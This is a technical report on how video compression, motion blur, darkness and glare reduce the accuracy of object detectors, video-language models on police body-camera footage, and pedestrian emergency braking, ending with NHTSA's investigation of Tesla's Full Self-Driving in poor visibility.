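When the noise is well above the quantisation step, each doubling of the noise adds about one bit per pixel. At 1,920 × 1,080 and 30 frames per second, that would add 62 Mb/s, about thirty times the highest bitrate cap in the 2019 test. An encoder with a fixed bitrate can't add those bits, so it enlarges the step until most of the noise rounds to zero, along with real detail of the same strength. In the earlier dusk example, keeping the short exposure and applying a gain of 16 made the noise four times as strong at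 the same brightness. The encoder would need a step roughly four times as large to hold its bitrate. A short exposure prevents motion blur, but when bandwidth is limited, the encoder may remove some of the detail that the short exposure preserved.

Using *VC-1K*, a set of 1,007 phone videos released by Meta, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) confirmed that dark clips are harder to compress and attributed this largely to sensor noise. The fastest settings of two encoders for AV1, a newer format than H.264, did noticeably worse on these clips. However, only 83 clips were dark or poorly lit, and the researchers first shrank all the videos to 360 lines, which averages away some noise. They also scored fidelity to the original picture, so an encoder scored lower for removing noise even though a detector would do better without it. The effect on a detector could therefore be smaller or larger than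 the one they measured.

### Where the curve bends

In the 2019 test, YOLOv3 lost about 5, then 11, then 21 percentage points of its original score as CRF rose in steps of 6. In a second paper on the BLUE system, Baid, James and colleagues (2026) summarise other work showing a similar pattern, in which accuracy is often stable under mild to moderate compression and then falls non-linearly. But this stable range may be short or absent for small and thin objects.

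Drone images are a hard case because many of the objects in them are tiny. Qi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are*, ran YOLOv8m on 1,610 drone images in which 36% of the labelled objects cover less than 16 × 16 pixels. Compressing the images to about 0.2 bits per pixel with AVIF, the still-image version of AV1, cut the detector's already low score on these tiny objects by nearly half, from 8.72 AP on uncompressed images to 4.58.

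Fezeu and colleagues tested 3D object detection for driving. Using camera images alone, the detector scored 0.32 mAP before heavy compression. Switching from Motion JPEG, which compresses each frame separately, to H.265 cut the bitrate from 88 to 5 Mb/s, but at low H.265 quality bicycles became almost undetectable. H.265 also reduced accuracy much more than H.264 did, probably because the H.265 streams were compressed more heavily, since H.265 normally keeps more detail at the same bitrate.

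In *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks*, Zhang, Sleder and colleagues (2026) tested a different detector at five strengths of Motion JPEG compression. Detection worsened steadily as compression increased, most of all for pedestrians and motorcycles. The mildest setting reduced the data to a fifth of its original size, while the pictures still looked much like the originals. The test covered only 81 samples, so the exact relationship between compression and accuracy is uncertain, but a picture that looks fine to an engineer is weak evidence that a detector will work well on it.

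### Compression and motion blur on the same model

Few studies test the same model on both compression and blur. *CAM-VFD* (Elkhodary, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) does so with a classifier that labels videos as real or AI-generated. The classifier looks for contradictions between appearance, depth and motion over 16 frames. The table shows its accuracy on videos from a generator called SVD, alongside that of DeMamba, an earlier classifier.

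| Condition | CAM-VFD | Points lost | DeMamba | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 90.2 | | 84.3 | |
| H.264, CRF 18 | 89.8 | 0.4 | 82.1 | 2.2 |
| H.264, CRF 28 | 88.4 | 1.8 | 77.8 | 6.5 |
| H.264, CRF 32 | 83.9 | 6.3 | 69.0 | 15.3 |
| Motion blur, kernel of 7 | 83.0 | 7.2 | 70.2 | 14.1 |
| Motion blur, kernel of 21 | 76.7 | 13.5 | 61.4 | 22.9 |

CAM-VFD lost less than 2 points up to CRF 28 and another 4.5 between CRF 28 and CRF 32. For both classifiers, a blur kernel of 7 lowered performance about as much as CRF 32 did, and a kernel of 21 lowered it considerably more. On videos from a second generator, CogVideo, CAM-VFD lost 8.1 points at CRF 32, 7.9 with the smaller kernel and 13.7 with the larger. Elkhodary and colleagues expected strong motion blur to be the worst case because it directly damages the motion evidence.

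The equivalence between CRF 32 and a kernel of 7 may not hold for other systems. The classifier shrinks every frame to 256 × 256 pixels, which hides some compression damage, and a blur of 7 pixels matters much more on a small frame than a large one. Small differences in score are also unreliable. On the CogVideo videos, CAM-VFD scored higher under the stronger of two Gaussian blurs (98.5) than under the weaker (95.9). The study didn't combine compression with blur, as a real night camera would.

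A more serious gap is that these accuracies appear to measure only the share of generated videos the model detects, because the collection keeps its real videos in a separate group. If compression made the model label real videos as generated, the table wouldn't show it.

*Mind the Rift* (2026) suggests that this can happen. Its classifier for AI-generated video was 98.9% accurate on 996 clean samples. The table shows how H.264 compression affected it. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen generated video above a randomly chosen real one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

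| H.264 bitrate | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kb/s | 63.0 | 75.7 | 55.3 |
| 1 Mb/s | 70.1 | 67.8 | 93.0 |
| 2 Mb/s | 80.6 | 85.4 | 95.0 |
| 4 Mb/s | 74.4 | 81.6 | 85.2 |
| 8 Mb/s | 64.4 | 76.3 | 65.7 |

Accuracy and F1 together show which kind of error the model made. If "generated" is the positive class, as is usual, the clean scores imply that about 58% of the samples were generated. At 500 kb/s the model must then have caught almost all of the generated videos but wrongly flagged nearly nine in ten real ones. At 1 Mb/s it instead missed nearly half of the generated videos. Its AUC at that bitrate was 93%, so it still ranked the videos well, but its fixed threshold was in the wrong place. Resetting the threshold on compressed samples might recover much of the lost accuracy.

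Compression doesn't explain the 16-point fall from 2 to 8 Mb/s, since more bits should preserve more detail. *Mind the Rift* attributes such reversals to the small sample and to interactions with its feature processing. Sampling error on 996 videos is only about 3 points either way, so the processing is the more likely cause. When results get worse as video quality improves, the tester should look for a fault before drawing conclusions about the model.

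### Retraining and coding for machines

Aqqa and colleagues suggested retraining detectors on compressed frames, but they did not test this and warned that it might lower accuracy on clean frames. In the comparison of blur remedies, training on blurred images recovered far more accuracy than it lost. Training on compressed frames may well have a similar effect when some trace of the object survives, but it cannot recover a person whom the encoder has replaced with background.

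Retraining can also go wrong if classes are encoded differently, because the model may learn to recognise the encoding instead of the content. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports that early datasets for detecting fake images stored real pictures as PNG and generated ones as JPEG, and models learned to recognise the file format. A similar test with two video formats found a negligible effect on accuracy, but encoding every class the same way is an easy precaution.

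Another approach is to process the video before compressing it. *A Preprocessing Framework for Video Machine Vision under Compression* (2025) does this with a trained network placed before a standard encoder. The network reduced the bitrate needed for the same action-recognition accuracy by up to 17.6% with H.264 and 16.2% with H.265.

Qi and colleagues send only parts of each image. A detector on the drone proposes regions and estimates the probability that each detection is correct. The sender adds up these probabilities to get a region's utility u, measures its size c in bytes, and chooses whether to drop the region or send it at low or high quality, whichever gives the largest

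u − λ · c

where λ is the price of a byte. Take λ = 0.0005. A region with three faint detections, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, has a utility of 0.5. If it takes 300 bytes, its net value is 0.35 and it is worth sending. A large, obvious lorry with a probability of 0.9 that takes 4,000 bytes has a net value of −1.1.

The method drops large regions first when bits are scarce. As a result, it needed 42.4% fewer bits than a well-tuned system that selects regions by confidence to reach equal accuracy on tiny objects, but 25.4% more to do so on objects of all sizes. It would suit a search for distant swimmers better than a count of traffic.

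The Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG) began work on coding for machines in July 2019, according to *Recent Advances of End-to-End Video Coding Technologies for AVS Standard Development* (2026). The work has produced two draft standards. Video Coding for Machines still sends video, but the encoder can lower the resolution, leave out frames or favour the regions that matter to the task, and the receiver restores what it can before analysis. Feature Coding for Machines runs the first layers of the neural network at the camera and compresses their output, and the receiver runs the rest.

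Video Coding for Machines and Feature Coding for Machines are both still draft standards. SIGMM Records' *MPEG Column* reports that at MPEG's 156th meeting, the video standard advanced to Final Draft International Standard, the last draft stage before publication, and the feature standard reached Draft International Standard, one stage earlier. The next meeting is in January 2027.

In *CI-ICM* (2026), Faster R-CNN scored about 16 mAP points higher on images compressed with a still-image codec designed for machines than with a general-purpose learned codec at equal bitrates. The reference encoder for H.266, the successor to H.265, only matched the general-purpose codec. *Symmetric Entropy-Constrained Video Coding for Machines* (2025) argues that the MPEG approach relies heavily on hand-crafted tools, which are difficult to align fully with general video understanding. A buyer also has to consider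 whether anyone will need to watch the footage, because video with most of its frames or background missing may work well for a detector but be poor evidence in a dispute.

### How to test for compression damage

**The test should encode whole clips.** The JPEG corruption in ImageNet-C, the tests by Qi and colleagues and the Motion JPEG sweep all compress each picture alone, so they can't reproduce a skipped person or an error that lasts until the next keyframe. Their bitrates don't transfer to video either. At 1,920 × 1,080 and 30 frames per second, 0.2 bits per pixel is 12 Mb/s, whereas the surveillance videos of 2019 had at most 2 Mb/s, or 0.03 bits per pixel. The test should score frames throughout the clip, including those just before a keyframe.

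**Compression tests should start from lightly compressed originals.** If a camera has already saved its footage at CRF 32, accuracy will be low both before and after re-encoding at CRF 28. The re-encoding will appear almost harmless because most of the detail it would remove is already gone. Labels should come from the best version available, so that objects erased by compression still count as missed.

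Bitrate is a better basis than CRF for comparing codecs, because the same CRF number means different things in different encoders. In *Task-Aware Bitrate Thresholds for Codec-Robust Ultrasound Segmentation* (2026), AV1 needed CRF settings between 30 and 41 to match the picture similarity of H.264 at 18 to 28, while H.265 stayed within half a unit of H.264. Those were medical scans, so the conversion may differ for street scenes. Even within one codec, the same CRF produces a far higher bitrate for a busy street than for an empty corridor. Plotting accuracy against measured bitrate, separately for each kind of scene, avoids both problems.

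A compression test should use the installed system's bitrate cap, keyframe interval and speed setting, and the simplest way to ensure this is to pass the test footage through the camera's own encoder. A camera has to encode each frame as it arrives, so it has less time than a laboratory computer to search for good predictions of each frame. A test with H.264 needs closely spaced settings from about CRF 28 upwards, where the accuracy losses in these studies began to grow quickly. Night footage needs a separate sweep at the same bitrate cap.

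## Police body-camera footage

Body-camera footage often combines motion blur, darkness and compression damage, and nobody has a clean copy of the same scene for comparison. The white paper *Video Analysis for Body-worn Cameras in Law Enforcement* (2016) lists shaky video and people blocking one another from view among the obstacles to automatic analysis.

*EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 185 hours of publicly available video recorded by police in California, Texas, Illinois and Washington, D.C. A team of 33 students labelled the video second by second, marking whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical attention. The clips last 1 second, 10 seconds or one minute. Models are tested on classification, which means naming the action, and on multiple-choice questions. The researchers, from Princeton and the University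 of Pennsylvania, tested 12 video-language models (which take video and text and answer in text), including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL.

On one-minute clips, the best models were right about 77% of the time and the worst 11%. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) summarizes this as failing on basic details in one case out of four. All the models were tested on the same footage, so the 66-point gap between best and worst comes from differences between the models.

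Drawn weapons were hard to detect even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test. Overall accuracy can hide this kind of weakness. If a weapon is drawn in one of every 50 clips, a model that always answers "no weapon" is right 98% of the time but never detects one. Buyers should ask for precision and recall for each action.

The effect of blur also depends on clip length. A one-second clip has about 30 frames, and one quick turn of the camera can blur them all. A one-minute clip probably includes some clear frames, but frame sampling may skip the important one. *BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatic captions for Chicago police footage, sampled one frame per second. At that rate, a gun visible for half a second has a 50% chance of falling between two samples, and the model would then miss it however sharp the video is.

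### Blur as an explanation

According to Princeton Engineering, Olga Russakovsky, who led the research, attributes the poor results to models learning from staged, well-lit and clear video, while real body-camera footage is grainy, blurry and fast-moving. This is plausible, since detectors trained on sharp photographs lost most of their accuracy under strong blur and recovered much of it after training on blurred images.

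But body-camera footage differs from staged video in other ways too. Gonzalez Saez-Diez and colleagues themselves list crowded interactions and the rarity of high-stakes events alongside rapid camera motion. The first-person viewpoint is another difference, because the wearer's hands hide the objects they hold, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out.

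A rough calculation suggests that blur matters more for some drawn weapons than for others. When a camera turns, the length of the streak relative to the object is

ω · t · Z / W

where W is the object's width and ω, t and Z are the turning rate, exposure time and distance, as before. Take a pistol 20 centimetres long, a turn of 90 degrees per second and an exposure of 1/60 s. If a colleague holds the pistol 3 metres away, the streak is 39% of its length, enough to make it hard to recognise. If the camera's wearer holds it 60 centimetres from the lens, the streak is only 8%, and probably less because the hands turn with the body. A model that misses the wearer's own pistol more likely does so because hands cover it, it is outside the frame or the picture is dark.

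### Footage too unclear to judge

*Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage* (Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes work with the police department of Rochester, New York, as part of a project called OpenBWC. The researchers cut 15 incident recordings, about 2.2 hours in all, into 10-second windows. Annotators gave 428 of these windows a scene label (patrol car, outdoors or indoors) and an activity label. They chose "LOW_VIS" when darkness, blur, a blocked lens or a camera pointing down left too little evidence for a scene label. They used it for 82 windows, or 19%.

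Fast, irregular movement was more common when visibility was poor. Annotators saw it in 33% of the low-visibility windows and 8% of the outdoor ones. Low-visibility windows made up less than a fifth of the total but accounted for 27 of the 53 with such movement.

This makes a simple comparison of clear and unclear footage misleading. Suppose a model is right on 90% of calm windows and 50% of vigorous ones, whatever the picture quality. If foot pursuits, which annotators marked in 10% of outdoor windows and no low-visibility ones, also count as vigorous, the model would score about 83% outdoors and 77% in low visibility. A tester could easily report a 6-point loss from poor visibility even though visibility had no effect on the model.

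Poor visibility also tends to persist. At least three-quarters of the low-visibility windows preceded another in the labelled sequence, so if a system fills in an unclear window from its neighbours, those neighbours will often be unclear too.

Srbinovska and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. The best classifier gave the correct scene label to 79% of test windows. The most common error was to label a low-visibility window "outdoors". Some of those labels may have been correct, since a dark street is still outdoors, but the annotators had judged that the picture didn't show enough to tell.

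The system can also report "LOW_VIS" instead of a scene label when the classifier's highest probability for any scene falls below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a window scored 0.4 for outdoors and 0.3 for indoors would be labeled "LOW_VIS", but one scored 0.8 for outdoors would be labeled outdoors even if a person could see nothing in it. The threshold is useful because low confidence often coincided with windows that people also found hard, but it can't catch mistakes made with high confidence.

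The most accurate activity classifier scored 88%, but none of the versions detected a single foot pursuit. Overall accuracy hides this failure because about 81% of the labelled windows show routine activity. A model that always predicted "routine" would score almost as high.

A second Rochester study, *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026), asked two annotators how urgently a person should review each of 500 windows, this time 30 seconds long. One annotator found 34 windows impossible to assess and the other 23, because of blocked cameras, views that missed the action or severe darkness. Only 11 windows were on both lists. The share of windows that couldn't be assessed is lower than in the first study, perhaps because a longer window is more likely to include a clear moment. OmniEye, the system under test, sorts every window into "Boring", "Could be interesting" or "Must absolutely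 watch". It has no category for windows that nobody can judge, so even a nearly black one gets a rating.

Discarding unclear windows would be a mistake, because a blocked picture could itself be evidence. Human Rights Watch's *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026) describes how the organisation used AI to search about 4,000 hours of police footage from a raid in Rio de Janeiro in October 2025, in which 122 people died. The organisation trained one model to find recordings that continued while something covered the lens. Researchers found widespread tampering with cameras, often during arrests, shootouts and entries into homes.

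The software initially missed another case, in which an officer took off a camera outside a house and left it there for over an hour. The camera still recorded an image, so a check for covered lenses did not flag it. Image quality alone is a poor guide to whether a recording shows what happened.

### A comparison that would isolate blur

One option is to measure each real clip's blur, brightness, crowding and how much of the action is in view, then use a regression to compare clips of the same action. Feng and Zhou used a similar regression to separate the effect of an object's speed from the effects of its size and the light. This would take little extra work, because the labelled footage already exists. But a struggle causes both blur and confusion, and a regression can separate the two only if there are enough sharp clips of struggles and blurred clips of calm scenes.

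A better test would record the same event at two levels of quality. Two cameras could share one view through a beam splitter, as on the PEOD car. One would use a short exposure and a sensitive sensor, and the other would be set up like an ordinary body camera. Viewpoint, crowding and action would be identical, so any difference in score would come from the cameras. The beam splitter is probably too bulky for a real patrol, but actors could perform an arrest or draw a dummy weapon. Repeating the scene with the lights dimmed would test the effect of darkness, though actors never repeat their movements exactly. Adding artificial blur to clear clips, as tests of video-language models do, would be easier still, but it only approximates the blur from a real camera.

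People should also answer the same questions from the same clips. If they can identify a weapon that the model misses, the footage contains enough information to detect it. If people miss it too, a better model is unlikely to help, and the department needs a better camera.

Testers should run the test with and without sound. Sound can help a model answer correctly about something barely visible, so its score may hide the effect of poor picture quality. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a model processing footage of a chase and struggle on a dark street inferred from overlapping voices and brief glimpses that other officers were present.

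### Newer models and unsupported claims

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 date from 2025, and stronger models have come out since. Princeton Engineering reports that models have not substantially improved on real body-camera video, but it names only models from 2025 or earlier. The researchers also didn't test any of the specialised commercial tools that police departments already use.

Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested three models from 2026 and their own system on 27 public recordings from British police cameras, totaling 118 minutes. Each system had to list events of 16 types, such as Taser use or handcuffing, with start and end times. A detection counted if the type matched and the times had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.3. For example, if annotators marked a restraint from 10 to 20 seconds and a model reported it from 15 to 25, the two intervals would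 share 5 of the 15 seconds they cover together, giving an IoU of 0.33, which passes. The table gives the F1 score for events and the share of reported events that the recording did not support.

| System | Event F1 | Unsupported events |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's system | 63.1 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% |

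These scores aren't comparable with EgoPolice's 77%, because finding and timing events in a recording is a different task from answering questions about a short clip. But they show that the output of newer models still includes events that the footage doesn't support.

Mustafa and Husain counted duplicates and doubtful cases as unsupported, so not every unsupported event was invented. Of the 25 events that people put in this category, 5 were partly supported and 5 were uncertain. Another AI model judged the events, and it agreed with people on 96 of the 100 events checked. Events could count as supported if they were either seen or heard, so the figures don't measure vision alone.

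Mustafa and Husain chose recordings that varied in light, camera motion and obstruction, but they break down the results by length, sound and type of release. The lowest scores came from three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, where their own system's F1 was 49.7. People who are shouting are often also struggling or running, so the picture may well have been poor too. Three recordings that broadcasters had released with captions or logos scored 9 to 12 points below unedited ones, even after the researchers removed the marked segments. Extra compression by the broadcasters is one possible cause, but with only three recordings, differences between the incidents could easily explain the gap.

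### Sorting footage for people to review

Jihoon Chung, a lead author of EgoPolice, told Princeton Engineering that even 95% accuracy would be too low for real use. The other lead author, Max Gonzalez Saez-Diez, said the reason is trust, because people will always question whether a system helps if it fails in one case out of 20.

The rarity of serious events makes the problem worse. Suppose a department has 10,000 one-minute clips and a weapon is out in 50 of them. A model that classifies 95% of each group correctly would find 47 or 48 of the 50, but also raise about 500 false alarms. Only 9% of its alarms would be real, so if they went straight into police records, most of the weapons recorded would be errors.

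The same model could still be useful for sorting. A reviewer could watch only the 545 or so flagged clips instead of all 10,000, an 18-fold reduction, and dismiss the false alarms. Russakovsky expects AI to cut review time by a hundredfold or more, with a person always involved. In this example, a hundredfold cut would leave 100 clips to review, of which only about 50 could be false alarms, so the model could wrongly flag no more than about 0.5% of the clips without a weapon.

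OmniEye's results in Rochester support using AI to decide which footage people watch first. One annotator rated 18% of all windows high priority, compared with 60% of the 25 windows that OmniEye scored as most unusual. Using it to rule out footage would be much riskier, because skipping every window it called "Boring" would have missed 147 of the 278 that this annotator thought worth reviewing, including 42 of the 90 rated high priority. The other annotator thought only 59 windows worth reviewing, so the size of the loss depends heavily on who is judging.

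A sorting system will probably miss the most in dark and shaky footage, so a careful department would send unclear windows to a person as well, which limits the time saved. If 19% of windows are unclear, as in the first Rochester study, review time can fall by a factor of five at most. If 5% to 7% are unclear, as in the second study, it can fall by a factor of roughly 15 to 20 at most.

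## Cars in darkness and glare

A police department can set an unclear recording aside for someone to watch later, but a car whose camera can't pick out a pedestrian has a second or two to brake, or must rely on a driver who may have stopped paying attention. Police also record the light in which real crashes happen, which provides evidence not available from detector scores.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) warns a driver of an impending collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Versions that respond to pedestrians use a camera, radar or both.

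### Crashes on lit and unlit roads

*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared cars with and without pedestrian AEB. Cicchino works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. She used models from 2017 to 2020 on which the system was optional, so the two groups were otherwise nearly the same, and found 1,483 pedestrian crashes in police records from 18 states. Cars with the system had 27% fewer of these crashes per year of insurance.

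Insurance records don't show how often a car travels on dark roads, so Cicchino used a second method to compare AEB's effect at different light levels. It measures exposure by how often a car is hit from behind, which pedestrian AEB shouldn't affect. If equipped cars have 15 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, and unequipped cars have 20, the odds ratio is 15/20, or 0.75. A ratio below 1 suggests that AEB reduces pedestrian crashes.

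| Light | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.68 | 0.51–0.91 |
| Dawn, dusk, or dark with street lighting | 0.67 | 0.44–1.01 |
| Dark without street lighting | 1.32 | 0.75–2.33 |

The estimate of 1.32 is too imprecise to show that AEB causes crashes on unlit roads at night. Only about 70 of the 646 crashes in this analysis (11%) happened in those conditions, and the interval runs from a 25% reduction to more than a doubling. There is stronger evidence that AEB was less effective on unlit roads than in daylight (p = 0.03), and it may have had no effect on unlit roads.

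Darkness may be only part of the reason. AEB also showed no benefit where the speed limit was 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, and unlit roads are often fast ones. Cicchino adjusted for the speed limit, but about 70 crashes are few for separating the effects of two conditions that so often occur together. Either condition makes it harder for a camera to detect a person in time, since a fast car has to detect them while they are still distant and small in the picture.

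According to IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), 36% of fatal US pedestrian crashes in 2020 happened in the dark without street lighting, compared with 14% of all pedestrian crashes.

### Night tests on a track

Testers on a track can control the car's speed, the light and the pedestrian. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) describes a test in which the ambient light stays below 1 lux, about the level of a full moon. An adult-sized dummy either crosses the road as the car approaches at 12 or 25 mph (about 20 or 40 km/h), or represents someone walking along the edge of the lane as the car approaches at 25 or 37 mph (about 40 or 60 km/h). The testers do each run five times with low beams and five with high beams, and score the average reduction in speed.

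Of the first 23 vehicles, 4 earned the top rating of superior, 7 earned advanced, 8 earned basic and 4 received no credit. In the daylight test, 19 of the 23 had earned one of the top two ratings. Three of the basic ratings went to Volkswagens that use only radar, and IIHS calculated those ratings from the cars' daylight results. Of the other 20 vehicles, 11 earned superior or advanced. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in both scenarios at every speed, with both low and high beams.

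*Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 5,894 IIHS test runs with 212 vehicles from 2018 to 2023. According to its model, the average system can brake in time at closing speeds below 67 km/h by day or on high beams at night, but only below 49 km/h on low beams at night. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 22 metres to stop from 67 km/h and 12 metres from 49 km/h, so low beams reduce the distance in which the average system can still stop by nearly half.

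High beams restored the daytime limit, which suggests that the limit was lower in the dark because too little light reached the pedestrian. The camera may have used a long exposure, which blurred the crossing pedestrian, or a high gain, which obscured the pedestrian with noise. Measuring the car's speed can't distinguish between the two.

These tests also don't measure the camera alone. For *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), IIHS ran its daylight test on eight small SUVs in full darkness. The Volkswagen Taos, which used only radar, did about as well as in daylight, when it was the worst of the eight. The two best in the dark, from Toyota and Ford, combined camera and radar. The Subaru Forester and Chevrolet Trailblazer, which had cameras but no radar, roughly matched the other three cars, which had both. With only eight cars, it is hard to say what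 radar contributes. But in a car with both sensors, a good night score could come mostly from the radar, in which case it wouldn't help someone choose a camera.

### Clothing and street lighting

*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, January 2025) reports a test of whether reflective clothing helps AEB. Three 2023 cars approached a crossing dummy at 25 mph (40 km/h) with their low beams on. The dummy wore black, black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, a reflective jacket, or white. The crosswalk lighting was set to 0, 10 or 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux. The table gives the average speed reduction for two of the cars, where 100% means a full stop before the dummy.

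| Car | Added light | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, hit the dummy once in the whole test. The CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and the CX-5 in 88%. With the dummy in black and no added light, high beams raised the CR-V's speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the CX-5's from 30% to 68%.

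The result for the strips is worrying because road workers wear something similar. A driver recognises the moving pattern as a person walking, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for it at all. IIHS doesn't know why. The strips may reflect the headlamp beam straight back to the car and saturate the camera's pixels while the body between them stays black, so the frame contains a few bright bars and nothing shaped like a person. The reflective jacket forms a torso-sized patch, which might be why the Mazda slowed for it.

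More light didn't always help either. With the dummy in white, the CR-V did worse at 20 lux than at 10. Some of this could be chance, because there seem to have been few runs per condition. One collision was 2% of the Forester's runs, which implies about 40 to 65 runs over 13 combinations of clothing and light, or three to five for each. But the results for the strips were zero in two cars at all three light levels, which chance is unlikely to explain. In the journal version of the study, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) suggest that the hardware may be inadequate or that the detection software may not handle the different ways people look at night.

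The CR-V had earned an advanced rating in the institute's own night evaluation, where the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. But it didn't slow for a dummy in black when it was using low beams and there was no street lighting. The rating isn't wrong, because it also takes account of high beams, but a buyer could easily think it covers more than it does. Darkening a set of test images in steps would also have missed the problem with the strips, which cause trouble only when a headlamp shines on them.

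### What the US braking rule requires

FMVSS 127 is the US federal standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB). As amended by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), it requires the system to operate for pedestrians at any speed above 10 km/h and below 73 km/h. In track tests, the car must not touch the dummy. Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to pass cars that succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. NHTSA refused both requests.

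The night tests have no street lighting. Driving Vision News, a trade publication on vehicle lighting, reports that they use both low and high beams and include pedestrians crossing the road. These conditions are close to those in which only the Pathfinder had a clean record in 2022, although the two tests differ in speed and procedure.

Carmakers must comply with NHTSA's automatic emergency braking rule by 1 September 2029, and small manufacturers a year later. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both deadlines by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The current deadlines stand unless it adopts the change, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's formal publication to comment. NHTSA's reason is that 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate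 by Two Years*, 2026). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and a danger to road users (Perez, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, 2026).

IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to put automatic emergency braking (AEB) on nearly all new US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The dispute is therefore about how well AEB performs, and buyers can't assume that it works on an unlit road.

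FMVSS 127 also requires the car to detect any fault that leaves AEB unable to meet the standard, even if the fault is only an obstructed sensor, and to alert the driver with a warning light. Carmakers asked in 2024 for a procedure to test this, and the agency declined to write one. The November 2026 proposal would add procedures to check that a system detects a malfunction and alerts the driver. By then the agency had spent two years investigating a system that may have failed at a very similar task.

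### The investigation of Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. It relies on cameras alone to detect its surroundings. On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then the agency had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was examining six more incidents that might be related.

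The agency uses an engineering analysis to decide whether to close a case or seek a recall. Opening one does not mean the agency has found the cars defective.

The alleged defect in FSD is that, when visibility falls, its software fails to detect that the cameras are no longer good enough and to warn the driver appropriately. Tesla added this software, which the agency calls the degradation detection system, when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. A car with poor cameras would not have this defect if it always warned the driver in time.

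NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines "reduced visibility" as conditions, such as airborne dust or a light source, that the vehicle cannot clear and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. A footnote adds that headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear rain. Ordinary night driving is therefore mostly outside the investigation, which concerns sun glare, fog and dust.

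NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the preliminary evaluation, reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of the same kind, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The opening summary of the engineering analysis, which NHTSA published under the same title, adds that the incident data raise a broader concern that the software fails in this way both as first released and after an update. NHTSA reports the findings about the crashes as observations, but the broader statement only as a concern.

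Tesla started work on the update on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash and seven months after it happened. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Those three might still have happened, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver reacts. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

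The nine crashes among 3.2 million cars can show that detection failed, and how, but not how often. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The number of miles driven on FSD in glare or fog is also missing. A search that starts from crashes also leaves out any cases where the software warned the driver in time to avoid one.

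### What the regulator asked for

In its letter of 2 July, the agency makes 24 requests. It asks for FSD's maximum detection distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for counts of correct and false detections by the degradation software, with the thresholds Tesla used. It also asks for any studies of how drivers' ability to respond was affected when Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

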